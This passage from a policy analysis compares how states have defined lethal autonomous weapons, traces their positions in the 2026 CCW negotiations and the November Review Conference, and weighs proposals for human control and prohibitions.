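Neither the Dutch definition nor paragraph 25 mentions learning, so any special restriction on it has to come from other rules. In March 2026, the ICRC (2026) argued that machine learning which changes a weapon's functioning after activation can prevent users from understanding or predicting what it will do. It concluded that users then lack control over the weapon's effects, potentially making the weapon indiscriminate by nature. This is a reason to prohibit the swarm whether or not the definition includes learning. The GGE's final report also seems to separate the definition from the restrictions. According to the United Nations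 transcript, Türkiye said before adoption that it understood paragraph 36(d) to permit autonomous functions within mission parameters that a human had authorised. This suggests that the report deals with a weapon's departure from its orders in the operational rules.

Paragraph 25 is the broadest of the three definitions, but it may still not cover Ettinger's version of the swarm, the weapon most people would think of first. The swarm resembles Norway's hypothetical weapon that hunts three scattered combatants, but it has a longer list of names. Norway would include the swarm in the characterization. However, a government could argue from the chair's explanation that a commander who supplies forty names has determined a specific group of targets, so the swarm is not a LAWS in that attack. This argument would fail if the swarm added names of its own.

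### The verdicts compared

The munition in the table cannot be recalled and seeks any radar of one type. "Unsettled" means the wording supports more than one answer.

| Weapon | France, 2016 (technology) | Netherlands, 2017 (human role) | Paragraph 25, 2026 (tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-vehicle mine | No: it does not move or adapt | Unsettled: "selects", and when the attack begins | Unsettled for a pressure mine; probably yes for one that recognises types of vehicle: "identifying, selecting" |
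| Phalanx in automatic mode | No: a crew supervises it | No: the crew can stop it | Yes: "capable of" all three tasks, against a category |
| Missile that locks on after launch to a chosen target | No: a person validated the target | Probably no: the operator "selects" | No: "specific target" |
| Radar-hunting loitering munition | No: LAWS "do not currently exist" | Yes: "cannot be stopped" | Yes: a type of radar is a category |
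| Machine-vision drone, operator marks a vehicle | No: a person validated the target | Probably no: the operator "selects" | No: "specific target" |
| Same drone, any tank in an area | No with a working link; unsettled without one | Yes if people launch it expecting to be unable to stop it; otherwise no | Yes: "any tank" is a category |
| Learning swarm with no link to humans | Yes: "absolutely no link" | Yes while it keeps to "predefined criteria"; otherwise unsettled | Yes, unless people determined the specific targets |

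Paragraph 25 covers the most weapons. It clearly applies to Phalanx, the munition and the tank-hunting drone, and to the swarm in most of its uses. The French definition clearly applies only to the swarm, which no government admits to having. The Dutch definition falls between them, but whether it covers a weapon depends heavily on whether a radio works.

The two verdicts on the drone matter most to anyone writing rules. The drone's hardware and software are identical in both attacks. Only the order it is given differs, yet that moves the attack across the boundary of paragraph 25. The same happens when a commander sends the radar-hunting munition after one known radar instead of any radar of that type. In *Agenda item 5(b)* (2020), a statement on autonomous weapons, the United States asked whether the concerns were fundamentally about the type of weapon or about how people use it, giving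 the example of a missile that can recognise, select and engage tanks. Under paragraph 25, the classification of such weapons depends on both their type and their use.

This suits rules about conduct, such as a limit on the area or duration of a search, because a commander can apply them to each attack. It suits a ban on production or possession much less. An inspector who finds a thousand of these drones in a warehouse can establish that they can all select tanks, but not how many will ever receive an order to do so. If the exclusion applied to the weapon rather than the attack, a state could keep the whole stock by promising that operators would always mark a target first. It is safer to base possession rules only on the opening sentence, though governments have not yet agreed on this.

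The French and Dutch definitions respond instead to changes in a weapon's equipment. Installing a radio link in Harpy would take it out of the Dutch definition without changing which radars it attacks, and a link would do the same for the swarm under the French definition. Such changes are easier to inspect than an order, but they are also easier to make for show, since a link is of little use if the operator has no time to look at the picture.

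The results reflect these particular texts as much as the approaches behind them. France's definition is narrow because it requires several properties together, but a technology-centred definition that required only one could be very broad. If it covered every weapon that has no working link when it strikes, it would include most mines, Harpy, many missiles and the jammed drone whose operator had marked a tank. The Dutch text is likewise permissive for a human-centred definition. One that required a person to approve each strike would cover Phalanx in automatic mode, the munition, the tank-hunting drone and the swarm, as paragraph 25 generally does. It would also cover both kinds of mine, regardless of whether a pressure plate can select a target.

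## Which states back which approach

France's 2016 definition covered far fewer weapons than paragraph 25 does. France still joined the consensus on paragraph 25, as did Britain, China and Russia, which had also wanted much narrower definitions.

The table compares the approach that fifteen states took around 2016 to 2018 with their positions in 2025 and 2026. The only early texts from outside those years are the Pentagon's definition, from 2012, and Germany's description, from 2020. The labels "technology", "human role" and "tasks" refer to what each government used to decide hard cases. "Inferred" marks a position drawn from a government's conduct or general statements because it has not explicitly endorsed an approach. Austria, Brazil, India, Pakistan and Türkiye did not write any of the twelve official definitions that Taddeo and Blanchard collected for 2012 to 2020, though they may well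 have had firm views.

| State | Around 2016–2018 | Date and source | 2025–2026 | Date and source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Tasks, with a separate standard of "appropriate" human judgment | 2012, Pentagon directive | Tasks: calls the characterization flexible and clear | September 2026, United Nations |
| United Kingdom | Technology: understands "higher-level intent" | 2018, Taddeo and Blanchard | Tasks: proposed keeping "can" before the three verbs | 1 September 2026, United Nations |
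| France | Technology: no link to the chain of command | 2016, Taddeo and Blanchard | Tasks, with human control as a separate element | September 2026, United Nations |
| Germany | Human role: people wholly excluded from the decision | 2020, Taddeo and Blanchard | Tasks | 1 September 2026, United Nations |
| Netherlands | Combined: tasks, plus an attack nobody can stop | 2017, Taddeo and Blanchard | Tasks (inferred from its ambassador's work as chair) | September 2026, United Nations |
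| Switzerland | Tasks: any task governed by humanitarian law | 2017, Taddeo and Blanchard | Tasks: proposed "with force" without "lethal" | 1 September 2026, United Nations |
| Norway | Combined: tasks, minus tightly confined weapons already in use | 2017, Taddeo and Blanchard | Tasks, with a narrow exclusion for specific targets | 1 September 2026, United Nations |
| Austria | No listed definition | To 2020, Taddeo and Blanchard | Tasks (inferred); humans must "always remain in control" | September 2026, United Nations |
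| Brazil | No listed definition | To 2020, Taddeo and Blanchard | Tasks, with a time condition on the exclusion | 1 September 2026, United Nations |
| China | Technology: five characteristics, including learning | 2018, Taddeo and Blanchard | Combined (inferred): accepts tasks but seeks wider exclusions | 1 September 2026, United Nations |
| Russia | Combined: unmanned, not a munition; rejected functions alone | 2018, Russian working paper | Tasks (inferred from joining the consensus) | September 2026, United Nations |
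| India | No listed definition | To 2020, Taddeo and Blanchard | Combined: tasks, but tested by design and lethality | 31 August 2026, debate transcript |
| Israel | Human role (inferred): people always decide | 2018, Taddeo and Blanchard | Combined: tasks, with weight on who determines the target | 1 September 2026, United Nations |
| Türkiye | No listed definition | To 2020, Taddeo and Blanchard | Tasks (inferred): accepts the characterization as descriptive | 4 September 2026, United Nations |
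| Pakistan | No listed definition | To 2020, Taddeo and Blanchard | Tasks, broadly described | 31 August 2026, debate transcript |

### Doubtful labels

Sources disagree most about how to classify the United States. The SIPRI primer of 2016 grouped the Pentagon's definition with those based on the relationship between humans and machines. A House of Lords committee apparently saw it similarly. Taddeo and Blanchard report that the committee called Britain "out of step" because the British definition was about the system's intentions, while its partners' definitions were about whether a human intervenes. A task-based reading is also defensible, since the directive mentions two tasks and an absent operator in the same sentence. The task-based label seems better because the Pentagon deals with the quality of human judgment in a separate rule.

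France's 2016 text could also count as human-centred, because it required a "total absence of human supervision". But France explained that this meant having no communication or control link, which an engineer can check for.

Norway was more tentative than its entry suggests. In 2017 it had not settled on a legal definition and was only describing how it used the term "fully autonomous weapons", by which it meant weapons that would search for, identify and attack targets, including people, with lethal force and without an operator intervening. It distinguished these from highly automatic weapons already in use that operate within very tight limits of space and time. Norway therefore listed tasks but judged the difficult cases by the conditions of use, much as it did in 2026 with the convoy of tanks.

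In a 2018 statement, Israel argued that people are always the ones who use weapons and make the decisions, and that nobody should describe LAWS as "deciding" anything. This position hardly fits any of the three approaches, though it is closest to the human-centred one. It sets no minimum for the human role. If people always decide, every weapon is under human control, so the statement gives no basis for distinguishing one weapon from another.

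The Dutch entry for 2026 is the weakest inference in the table because Robert in den Bosch drafted paragraph 25 as chair, and a chair looks for wording that everyone can accept. He told the Review Conference's preparatory committee that the result did not reflect "the preferred outcome of any single delegation", according to the United Nations transcript. His text omits the Dutch condition of 2017 that nobody can stop the attack, but that does not prove the Dutch government has dropped it.

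### How the positions moved

The task-based description was already in use at the first CCW meeting on the subject, in 2014. According to the official report, quoted by Taddeo and Blanchard, many speakers named the capacity to select and engage a target without human intervention as a relevant element. Technical properties also remained under discussion for years. In 2019 the GGE was still listing potential characteristics such as self-adaptation, the ability to redefine goals and the ability to "self-initiate". By 2026, governments had stopped insisting on such properties as conditions.

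France's position changed the most among the European states. It first described LAWS as weapons with no link to any person, and later moved to a broad, technologically neutral description. Britain gave up its own definition and then helped to draft the common one. Russia's change is harder to interpret. In 2018 it opposed defining LAWS by functions alone. In 2026 it accepted a text built on functions, but it does not seem to have changed its mind about the weapons. A week after the report was adopted, Russia's delegate told the preparatory committee that its position on regulation was unchanged and that LAWS could greatly help states comply with humanitarian law.

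The movement is probably partly due to the exclusion for specific targets, which now keeps some weapons outside the definition that technical thresholds used to keep out. A government worried about its homing missiles no longer needs a definition that requires "understanding" or learning, as long as it can exclude a missile whose target a pilot chose. This would explain why China, India and Israel argued so hard over the exclusion and its time condition. They were using the exclusion to protect what France, Britain and China had once protected through technical thresholds.

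The second reason is that delegations negotiated the definition of LAWS and the rules for them as one package. The December 2025 rolling text of the CCW GGE on LAWS opens with the understanding that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus". A state could therefore tolerate a broad category if the rules for it were light. The rules did become lighter. Brazil told the preparatory committee that the final version had diluted the language on prohibitions and no longer recognised the ban on weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate or limit. Norway regretted the absence of a requirement for human authorisation of material changes to a weapon's mission and target parameters. Ireland listed other elements lost from the chair's text of 5 June, including legal reviews of modified systems and any role for ethical perspectives.

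The timing does not prove that anyone traded the cuts for the definition. The three verbs were in the draft months before the final cuts, and the United States might have demanded the cuts whatever the definition was. It has used a task-based definition since 2012, so it did not need a concession to accept another.

A third reason is that the weapons came into use. In November 2026 Brazil's delegate told the Review Conference that these were not weapons of the future, since armed forces already used them. A definition of LAWS as systems that "do not currently exist" was easier to defend in 2016 than after machine-vision drones had been used in Ukraine for several years.

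The new disagreements do not divide states in the same way as the old ones. On 1 September, Germany, Norway, Canada, Belgium and Japan backed the British proposal to keep "can" before "identify, select and engage", and South Africa accepted it, as the United Nations transcript shows. Israel preferred "to" because it linked the components that operate together more clearly to these functions. "To" suggests a purpose, so it could have excluded equipment that is able to perform the functions but is intended for another purpose. Britain and Japan, which are wary of a binding treaty, agreed on the wording with Norway and Belgium, which want one.

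### The explanation from interest

UNIDIR predicted in 2017 that both supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons would look for a definition that served their aims. In the simplest case, a state would choose a definition that excludes its own weapons.

Russia said openly that it wanted the definition of autonomous weapons to exclude existing automated systems, and its exclusion of munitions protects a large class of weapons. The British government gave fear of a ban as its main reason for refusing to adopt any definition in 2024. China presented diplomats with a definition that required five demanding characteristics, although a much broader one had circulated in its armed forces since 2011. Some states that did not oppose a treaty also excluded existing weapons. Norway's 2017 description set aside weapons "already in use". The Dutch definition covers only weapons whose attack nobody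 can stop, so it leaves out Goalkeeper, a Dutch-made naval gun, as long as its crew can switch it off.

Israel's position in 2026 fits too. It wanted to delete the time condition that might have brought long searches for a single target into the characterization, and an Israeli company makes Harpy and Harop, which can search for a long time. This is only circumstantial evidence of a motive, since Singapore also found the condition unworkable, for reasons that apply to any armed force.

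Some states, however, have backed definitions that cover, or could cover, their own weapons. The United States has one of the world's largest arsenals, and its definition covers Phalanx, which its navy operates. Switzerland proposed a definition so broad that almost every modern weapon might qualify, including those of the Swiss army. Germany accepted a text in 2026 that covers its MANTIS air-defence system, and Norway accepted one without its old exemption for weapons in use.

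India and Pakistan are difficult cases for the theory that states back definitions that serve their interests. They face each other across a border and both have large armed forces, yet India wanted the characterization to depend on what designers intended, while Pakistan warned against making it too narrow. Pakistan may expect to lose an arms race and therefore want rules that restrain its richer neighbour. But if interest can explain support for a broad definition as easily as for a narrow one, it can't predict which a state will back.

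A better explanation is that governments judge a definition together with the rules they expect to follow from it. The Pentagon's directive does not ban the weapons it defines, so a broad definition places few limits on the United States. Switzerland said that its definition did not prejudge regulation, and France and Pakistan made the same point about paragraph 25. If so, states with many autonomous weapons can accept a broad definition but will resist strict rules for everything it covers. The United States behaved roughly this way in September 2026. Its delegate praised the characterization in the preparatory committee, days after its diplomats had helped to remove operational requirements from the same report.

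If negotiators try to apply a prohibition or a demanding control rule to all LAWS in 2027 and 2028, this version of the explanation from interest implies that some of the governments that accepted paragraph 25 will start asking for more exclusions. If none do, that explanation will look much weaker.

China's position is hard to explain on either version, because it is a major military power that was reportedly willing in November 2026 to accept a binding protocol. Perhaps it expects a protocol to prohibit only weapons close to those described by its five characteristics, in which case it would give up nothing. It may also see some advantage in appearing more cooperative than the United States. There is little evidence for either explanation.

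### What the September consensus committed states to

The GGE report formally committed states to very little. It recommended that the Review Conference "consider and endorse" the agreed elements, without prejudice to later discussions, and decide by consensus how the work should continue. States do not sign or ratify such a report. Panama's delegate noted that its elements are not binding and that nobody can interpret them in a way that conflicts with existing obligations, such as the prohibition of indiscriminate attacks.

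Most parties joined the consensus by not objecting to the text. Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026) announced that the 128 parties had agreed on the basic elements for defining lethal autonomous weapons and their use, which is procedurally correct. But by the morning of the last day, only 53 states had spoken for themselves in the session's formal meetings, according to Automated Decision Research, the monitoring arm of the campaign against these weapons (*Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026).

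Türkiye set out most precisely what it was not agreeing to. Its delegate had prepared a statement for the moment of adoption but delivered it a few hours earlier, on the evening of 4 September, and asked for it to go into the record. According to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye was ready to join the consensus on several understandings:

- The characterization in paragraph 25 is descriptive and does not prejudge future understandings.
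- References to control and human judgment "do not establish new legal standards beyond existing IHL", and do not require constant direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use.
- Where the report uses "must", it reflects duties that a state already has. Türkiye is not a party to Additional Protocol I, and its acceptance of the text does not acknowledge that these duties are customary law binding on everyone.
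- The GGE's work should be neither a step towards a legally binding instrument nor the basis for one.
- Nothing in the report restricts legitimate research and industry or requires states to share source code or training data.

Türkiye's third understanding has the most practical effect. Under it, each state reviews new weapons according to its own obligations, so a state outside the protocol has no new duty. The report's paragraph on these legal reviews is one of those that use "must", so a reader might otherwise conclude that every party has now accepted a duty to carry them out.

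Türkiye is right that the report creates no new law, because the GGE had no power to create any. But this does not settle how much human control existing law already requires, which delegations had been arguing about all along. A government could agree with Türkiye and still believe that existing law requires a human able to intervene.

Other participants interpreted the same phrase in different ways. According to the United Nations transcript of the preparatory committee, the ICRC took the report to affirm that control and human judgment "must be retained in the use of force". France read it as reaffirming that humans exercise control over autonomous systems. Italy spoke of control exercised "directly or indirectly". Russia called human control important but left its "specific forms and methods" to each state. The United States said the group had explained why control and human judgment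 were necessary to comply with the law.

Delegations disagreed about whether the report had kept the two-tier approach, which prohibits some autonomous weapons and restricts the rest. France and Spain said it had, while Cuba regretted that it had not. They probably disagreed because they count different things as prohibitions. The report mentions weapons and attacks that humanitarian law already forbids, but it omits the two bans the ICRC had wanted, on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people.

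Before the consensus in September, a government could say that nobody knew what LAWS were, but it would now have to explain why a description it had accepted was not good enough. Colombia and Ireland went further and treated the chair's spoken explanation of paragraph 25 as part of the foundation for future work. If other states accept that, negotiators will start with the chair's reading of "capable" and "specific group" as well as the paragraph itself. The same record also contains Türkiye's reservations.

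### Support for a treaty

Support for a treaty is separate from support for a definition, and published counts of treaty support vary because they measure different things. Automated Decision Research had recorded 130 states that favoured a legally binding instrument in general. It counted 76 that wanted to start negotiations on the basis of the GGE's text, including a majority of CCW parties (70 of 128). Some of the 76 had not endorsed a binding instrument. All 76 had backed earlier drafts, the oldest from May 2025, so their support does not automatically extend to the weaker text that the group adopted.

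The core of this second group had set out its position the year before in a working paper that Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland (2025) submitted for 42 parties, with two observer states associated. France, Germany, Austria and Pakistan were among the 42. The paper called the rolling text a sufficient basis for negotiations, supported the two-tier approach and noted growing agreement on "context-appropriate human judgement and control", a phrase that was later dropped. It called for an "instrument" without saying whether it should be binding.

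Few states oppose a binding instrument, but they include most of the states whose participation matters militarily. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) quotes the director of Stop Killer Robots as saying that only about a dozen states are opposed, among them the United States, Israel and Russia. Opponents also account for much of the discussion in the GGE. Of the 26 states that spoke most in its March 2026 session, Automated Decision Research classed 13 as supporting a binding instrument, eight as not supporting one and five as undeclared.

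States divide differently on how to define autonomous weapons than on whether to adopt a treaty. Austria, Brazil and Pakistan want a broad characterization and a binding instrument. The United States has defined autonomous weapons by their tasks for longer than almost anyone, and it opposes a treaty. China proposed one of the narrowest definitions and called for a ban at about the same time. Türkiye accepted paragraph 25 but ruled out a treaty based on it in the same statement.

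Some governments also hold a middle position on the treaty. Switzerland aims for a binding instrument but is open to combining binding and political commitments. Norway wanted a mandate that allowed for prohibitions, regulations and guidelines. Singapore said that many would consider a binding instrument the gold standard, but that a premature one would hardly be effective if the states that build and operate the weapons did not join. This argument has some merit, but the same reasoning would let those states postpone any treaty indefinitely.

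Even supporters of a ban may have different weapons in mind. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reproduces a news report that nearly 100 countries favoured negotiations on banning "fully autonomous weapons" that kill without a human giving the final order to fire. A Reuters report carried in The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* says a similar number favoured rules on weapons with "varying degrees of autonomy", which is a much larger group of weapons.

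### The Review Conference of November 2026

States made competing proposals for the next mandate before the conference opened. In October, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. On 23 October Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador due to chair the committee on the subject, proposed a slower schedule, with 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028 and a draft protocol by the end (Løvold 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Both proposals called for a protocol, which is important because CCW protocols bind the states that accept them.

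The United States had asked in September for a multi-year mandate with more sessions each year and subgroups on legal and technical questions. India wanted more time to deliberate and a forum where states could compare how they apply the agreed elements domestically. Ireland had already said that further conceptual discussion was no longer appropriate. Panama suggested that the group meet for no more than five days if the old mandate continued unchanged.

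The conference opened on 16 November and was due to end on the 20th, but delegates finished after 4 a.m. on the 21st. They did not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Jurist reports that they asked the GGE to "elaborate by consensus" an instrument during 2027 and 2028, and put off deciding whether it will be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework until the drafting is done.

Russia led the opposition. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), a summary of a report in the Guardian, relays diplomats' complaints that Russia had been filibustering from the first day, while the American delegation sought a statement that everyone could accept. The United States opposed a binding mandate, but told the conference that President Trump and President Xi had discussed the need for human control over autonomous weapons that week. Eight months earlier,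 its delegation in the GGE had rejected the term "human control". The contrast suggests that the United States objects less to the idea or wording of human control than to the legal duties it might create, which would make the two positions compatible.

The positions of France and Germany are less clear. Bot Mutiny lists them with Britain, Japan, South Korea and Türkiye among countries that resisted a new binding law and preferred a non-binding agreement, but it also says that European and NATO states said they supported or would accept a new protocol. Both governments had signed the 2025 paper in favour of negotiations, and France had told the preparatory committee that the next mandate "could be" one for negotiating an instrument. Neither government had thereby committed itself to a binding text. They probably wanted negotiations and were flexible about the legal form, which would mean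 they agreed with the seven on procedure but not necessarily on substance.

Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 supporting states. Its headline, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, is a little stronger than Jurist's description, which includes states that were only open to negotiating an instrument. On either description, a large majority could not overcome the consensus rule.

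Reactions to the result depended on what people had expected. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called it a significant step forward. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement" but also spoke of a glass half full or half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who had worked on the treaties banning cluster munitions and nuclear weapons, said states can negotiate a treaty within 15 months and dismissed an American proposal for a five-year timetable. Two months earlier, Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) had judged the GGE's text a sufficient basis for negotiations, though it did not fully reflect the progress made.

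The new mandate requires the group to draft an instrument, whereas the old one called only for elements of one. But delegations must settle the definition and the rules before they know whether either will be binding. A government that fears a treaty therefore has good reason to negotiate as if every exclusion in paragraph 25 might later determine which of its weapons are legal.

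## Whether the three approaches can be combined

The group that starts drafting in 2027 will have to fit a description of the weapons, a standard of human control and some technical requirements into one instrument. In 2017 UNIDIR argued that the three approaches complement each other if states take them in the right order. States would first agree on the role they want people to keep, for operational, legal and ethical reasons. They would then identify the tasks that threaten this role when machines perform them. Finally, they would describe the technical features that future weapons should have or lack, and decide how to regulate them.

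For the munition over the village, states might agree that someone must be able to call off an attack if civilians appear. The task of searching for a long time with nobody watching threatens that ability, so states would require a data link and an abort command that work for as long as the search lasts. Each technical criterion then has a purpose, and a government can ask whether a particular link serves it.

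### Whether states can settle the human role first

The proposal requires states to agree on the human role before they know which weapons the agreement will restrict. UNIDIR thought states could start with the human role because people's legal responsibilities stay the same whatever the technology. The GGE's later work gives this view some support. In 2018 it noted that humans must retain responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on LAWS adopts 2018 report*. It did not agree on a description of LAWS until eight years later.

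But governments have found it much easier to agree on human responsibility than on human control. A government can accept the principle of responsibility without changing any weapon, because a commander who launches the munition and then stops supervising it is still responsible for what it hits. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 7, No. 7* pointed out that the GGE's 2019 report did not mention human control at all. Russia and the United States have even objected to naming human control as a critical issue for discussion, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Russia and US continue to block concrete measures*.

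One reason is that what a person can usefully do depends on the weapon. Suppose the agreed role is to be able to stop any attack until the moment of impact. An army with slow munitions could accept that, but a navy that relies on Phalanx could not, because nobody can react to a missile that is three seconds away. A government asked to accept such a role in the abstract will first check it against the weapons it has.

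Reaching Critical Will reports that in 2025 the GGE's chair asked delegations whether people can exercise judgement and control more indirectly "in certain systems or situations", for instance before the system selects a target by itself. Nobody can answer this question without specifying which systems. States can therefore agree on a general principle before specifying the systems, but probably not on anything precise enough to guide a commander.

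UNIDIR also assumed that settling the human role would show which tasks to worry about, and to some extent it does. If people must judge proportionality, a weapon that picks the target and the time of attack threatens their role, and software that estimates civilian deaths may too. Neither threatens it if people only have to start the attack. But governments named the tasks without settling the role, in the same year that the GGE left human control out of its report.

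Negotiators probably can't leave the technology until last either, because machines change what people can do. UNIDIR mentioned evidence that automation can damage the relationship between people and the systems they run. The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 are an example. If states first require "supervision" and then learn how badly people supervise fast systems, they will have to rewrite the human role. Negotiators will probably have to go through UNIDIR's three steps several times.

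### Definitions and rules

UNIDIR advises defining the category of weapons broadly before choosing what to regulate, which separates the definition of the weapons from the rules on what people may do with them. This advice starts with the machines, whereas UNIDIR's sequence of approaches starts with people. They are compatible if the agreed human role determines which applications are problematic.

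A text that uses meaningful human control both to define autonomous weapons and to regulate them can become circular. Suppose a treaty defines an autonomous weapon as one that operates without meaningful human control, and then requires meaningful human control over all autonomous weapons. The treaty would cover only weapons that violate it, because any weapon under such control would fall outside the definition.

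Such a treaty still makes sense as an indirect ban on uncontrolled weapons. Murder is similarly unlawful by definition, so courts decide whether a killing was murder and never whether a murder was allowed. The drawback is that the munition's lawfulness then depends entirely on whether its control is "meaningful", which the rule was supposed to settle. The state that owns the munition usually judges this first, and if it is satisfied with its own control, it can conclude that the treaty does not cover the munition at all. Duties to test autonomous weapons or train their crews would then apply to no lawful weapon.

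Germany's 2020 description would have this effect if a treaty combined it with a demand for human involvement. The Dutch definition of 2017 has a milder version of the problem. It covers only weapons whose attacks nobody can stop, so a rule requiring every autonomous weapon to have a working off switch would ban everything the definition covers. Separately, UNIDIR noted that the Dutch government supported meaningful human control but did not mention it in its definition, and that its paper did not explicitly call for regulating autonomous weapons that lacked such control.

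A definition and a rule can share a concept without becoming circular. In 2020, Article 36 proposed using the target profile in both. The definition would cover weapons that apply force when their sensor readings match a profile, and the rules would determine which profiles are acceptable. The definition would cover a weapon that targets radars and one that targets human bodies, but the rules could allow the first and forbid the second.

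### A broad description and two tiers of rules

The simplest way to avoid the circle is to define the weapons by their tasks and deal with human control in the rules. Article 36, the organisation that coined "meaningful human control", wanted in 2016 to write the lack of human control into the definition, but by 2024 it evidently no longer thought this necessary. Its *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024) welcomed a draft that described LAWS only as weapons that can select and engage a target, once activated, without further intervention by an operator.

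Under the two-tier approach, the rules prohibit some of the weapons described and set conditions for the rest. The munition over the village fits the description whether or not its software can change. It would be prohibited if it kept learning new kinds of target, so that nobody could foresee its effects. With frozen software, it would be allowed within limits on area and time. Keeping the description separate from the prohibitions helps because, as UNIDIR observed, some people see very little overlap between autonomous weapons and problematic ones, while others think the two are almost the same.

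The two-tier structure does not determine how much each tier contains. On 3 September 2026 Switzerland's delegate said that one test of the final text would be whether it kept "clear prohibitions of certain systems and effective regulations of others". The American delegate replied that the United States saw the text in much the same way and that the chair's draft handled this point well, according to the United Nations transcript. American concerns were about how the text stated the law. A government that opposes new law can support two tiers if the prohibitions cover only what is already illegal.

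The same session showed why rules are harder to agree on than descriptions when nobody knows whether the result will be binding. The chair had deleted a paragraph that, as Austria described it, dealt with manufacturing and other issues. He explained that some delegations could not accept "shall" because it is treaty language, while "should" risked weakening duties that states already have. Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted the deletion. Paragraph 25 avoided this difficulty because it was a description and contained no instructions.

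### The elements adopted in 2026

States have come closest to combining the three approaches in the set of elements in the GGE's report. According to the United Nations transcript, the chair told the Review Conference's preparatory committee that the elements describe the weapons, affirm humanitarian law and the related prohibitions, and require control and human judgment, with measures for achieving them. They also list ways to reduce risks over a weapon's life cycle and address responsibility and accountability.

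The paragraph numbers shifted during the last week. On the evening of adoption, according to the United Nations, Türkiye cited paragraphs 36(d) on mission parameters, 37 on legal reviews and 46(a), one of the recommendations. In the July draft, the elements ran to paragraph 46, so the final set is slightly shorter.

Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement from 1 September, shows that three days before adoption the measures for human control were still much the same as in the December 2025 draft. Two of them, the means of deactivation and the bar on a system changing its own parameters, are as much about engineering as about people. Nobody can switch off a munition that has no receiver, and whether software can rewrite its own target list depends on how the software is designed. At this level of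 detail, the human-centred and technology-centred approaches largely merge.

The July draft added explicit technical requirements that LAWS be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, along with a call for tests in realistic and variable conditions. ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) described such requirements as essential to making human control meaningful. For example, a commander can confine the munition to one valley for ten minutes, but cannot judge whether those limits are enough without knowing how often it mistakes a civilian transmitter for a military radar, which only testing can establish.

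These demands were not adopted. On 2 September, Mexico's delegate welcomed the references to predictability, explainability and traceability, and wanted tests to reflect the unpredictability of real combat, according to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *6th Meeting* (2026). Delegations were still discussing whether to qualify the terms with "adequately" or "sufficiently". The next day the chair kept the paragraph and added explanations, but acknowledged that some delegations did not regard these as agreed terms of humanitarian law. According to Human Rights Watch, the adopted text contains none of the four qualities and also dropped language on design and development.

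According to the chair, the remaining measures rest on a requirement that people can understand the use and expected effects of LAWS in different circumstances. He changed the draft to "can understand" on 3 September because actual understanding is difficult to ensure. That is a fair reason, but a manual that no operator has read might satisfy the new wording. The adopted combination is therefore lopsided, with a detailed description, a shortened list of measures for human control, and few technical requirements to support them.

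### What the ICRC would add

The ICRC called the July draft "a strong and sufficient basis" for negotiating a binding instrument. It said this before the final cuts, and even then it thought the instrument would need more than the draft contained. The ICRC does not want to ban all autonomous weapons, but Al-Monitor (2026) quotes its representative, Gisel, as saying that bans are essential for two categories, unpredictable weapons and those that target people. In August the ICRC proposed text to ban weapons that target people and to limit what the remaining weapons may attack.

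The ban would cover LAWS "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", and those whose target profile otherwise represents people. The ICRC doubted that such weapons could be used in a realistic battle without a significant risk of illegal attacks, because a wounded or surrendering soldier may look much like one still fighting. It also feared that police forces would adopt the weapons, and that armed groups would acquire or modify them.

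Its precedent is the anti-personnel mine, which, as the ICRC points out, states first restricted and later banned. The precedent also shows the difficulty, because states agreed on the ban outside the CCW, and the United States, Russia and China never joined it.

The proposed ban would not cover the munition over the village, even if it killed the radar's crew, because its target profile represents a radar. The ban might not cover Ettinger's swarm either, although the swarm targets named people and seems to be the kind of weapon the ban is meant for. The ICRC's text prohibits only LAWS that target people, and the swarm might not count as LAWS because of the exclusion for specific targets. Negotiators could close this gap by not applying that exclusion to weapons that target people.

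The ICRC's other addition would restrict LAWS to military objectives "by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. Other objects become lawful targets only because of their use, location or intended purpose. The ICRC's example is a civilian bus that carries soldiers but has returned to civilian use by the time the weapon strikes. A military radar's status will not usually change during a search, so a commander can judge it in advance with more confidence. The chair's rolling text still contained this limit in December 2025.

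Limiting the kinds of target a weapon may attack does less to prevent misidentification, because the duty to verify a target concerns the particular object, as the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* stresses. Such a limit therefore works best alongside a requirement that the weapon recognise those kinds of target reliably. The adopted text dropped this requirement, among other things.

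### The view that existing law is enough

Russia told the preparatory committee that it saw no convincing argument for additional preventive restrictions or prohibitions. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) argues that distinction limits how, when and where armed forces may use autonomous weapons, but cannot justify a blanket prohibition on existing or near-future ones. This is persuasive as a point about distinction, because a rule against attacking civilians does not by itself forbid a weapon that people can use without attacking civilians.

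This argument does not rebut the ICRC's position, because the ICRC openly says that some of its proposals would add to existing law, as the ban on anti-personnel mines did. Even if the law does not already contain a prohibition, it remains an open question whether states should adopt one.

The American objection is more practical. On 3 September the delegate said the text should state legal principles accurately and clearly mark anything that is not a legal principle, particularly because states belong to different treaties. Both governments had made similar arguments in 2024. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 12, No. 3*, Russia wanted to delete a paragraph whose concepts it did not consider legal categories, and the United States said existing law did not require those concepts.

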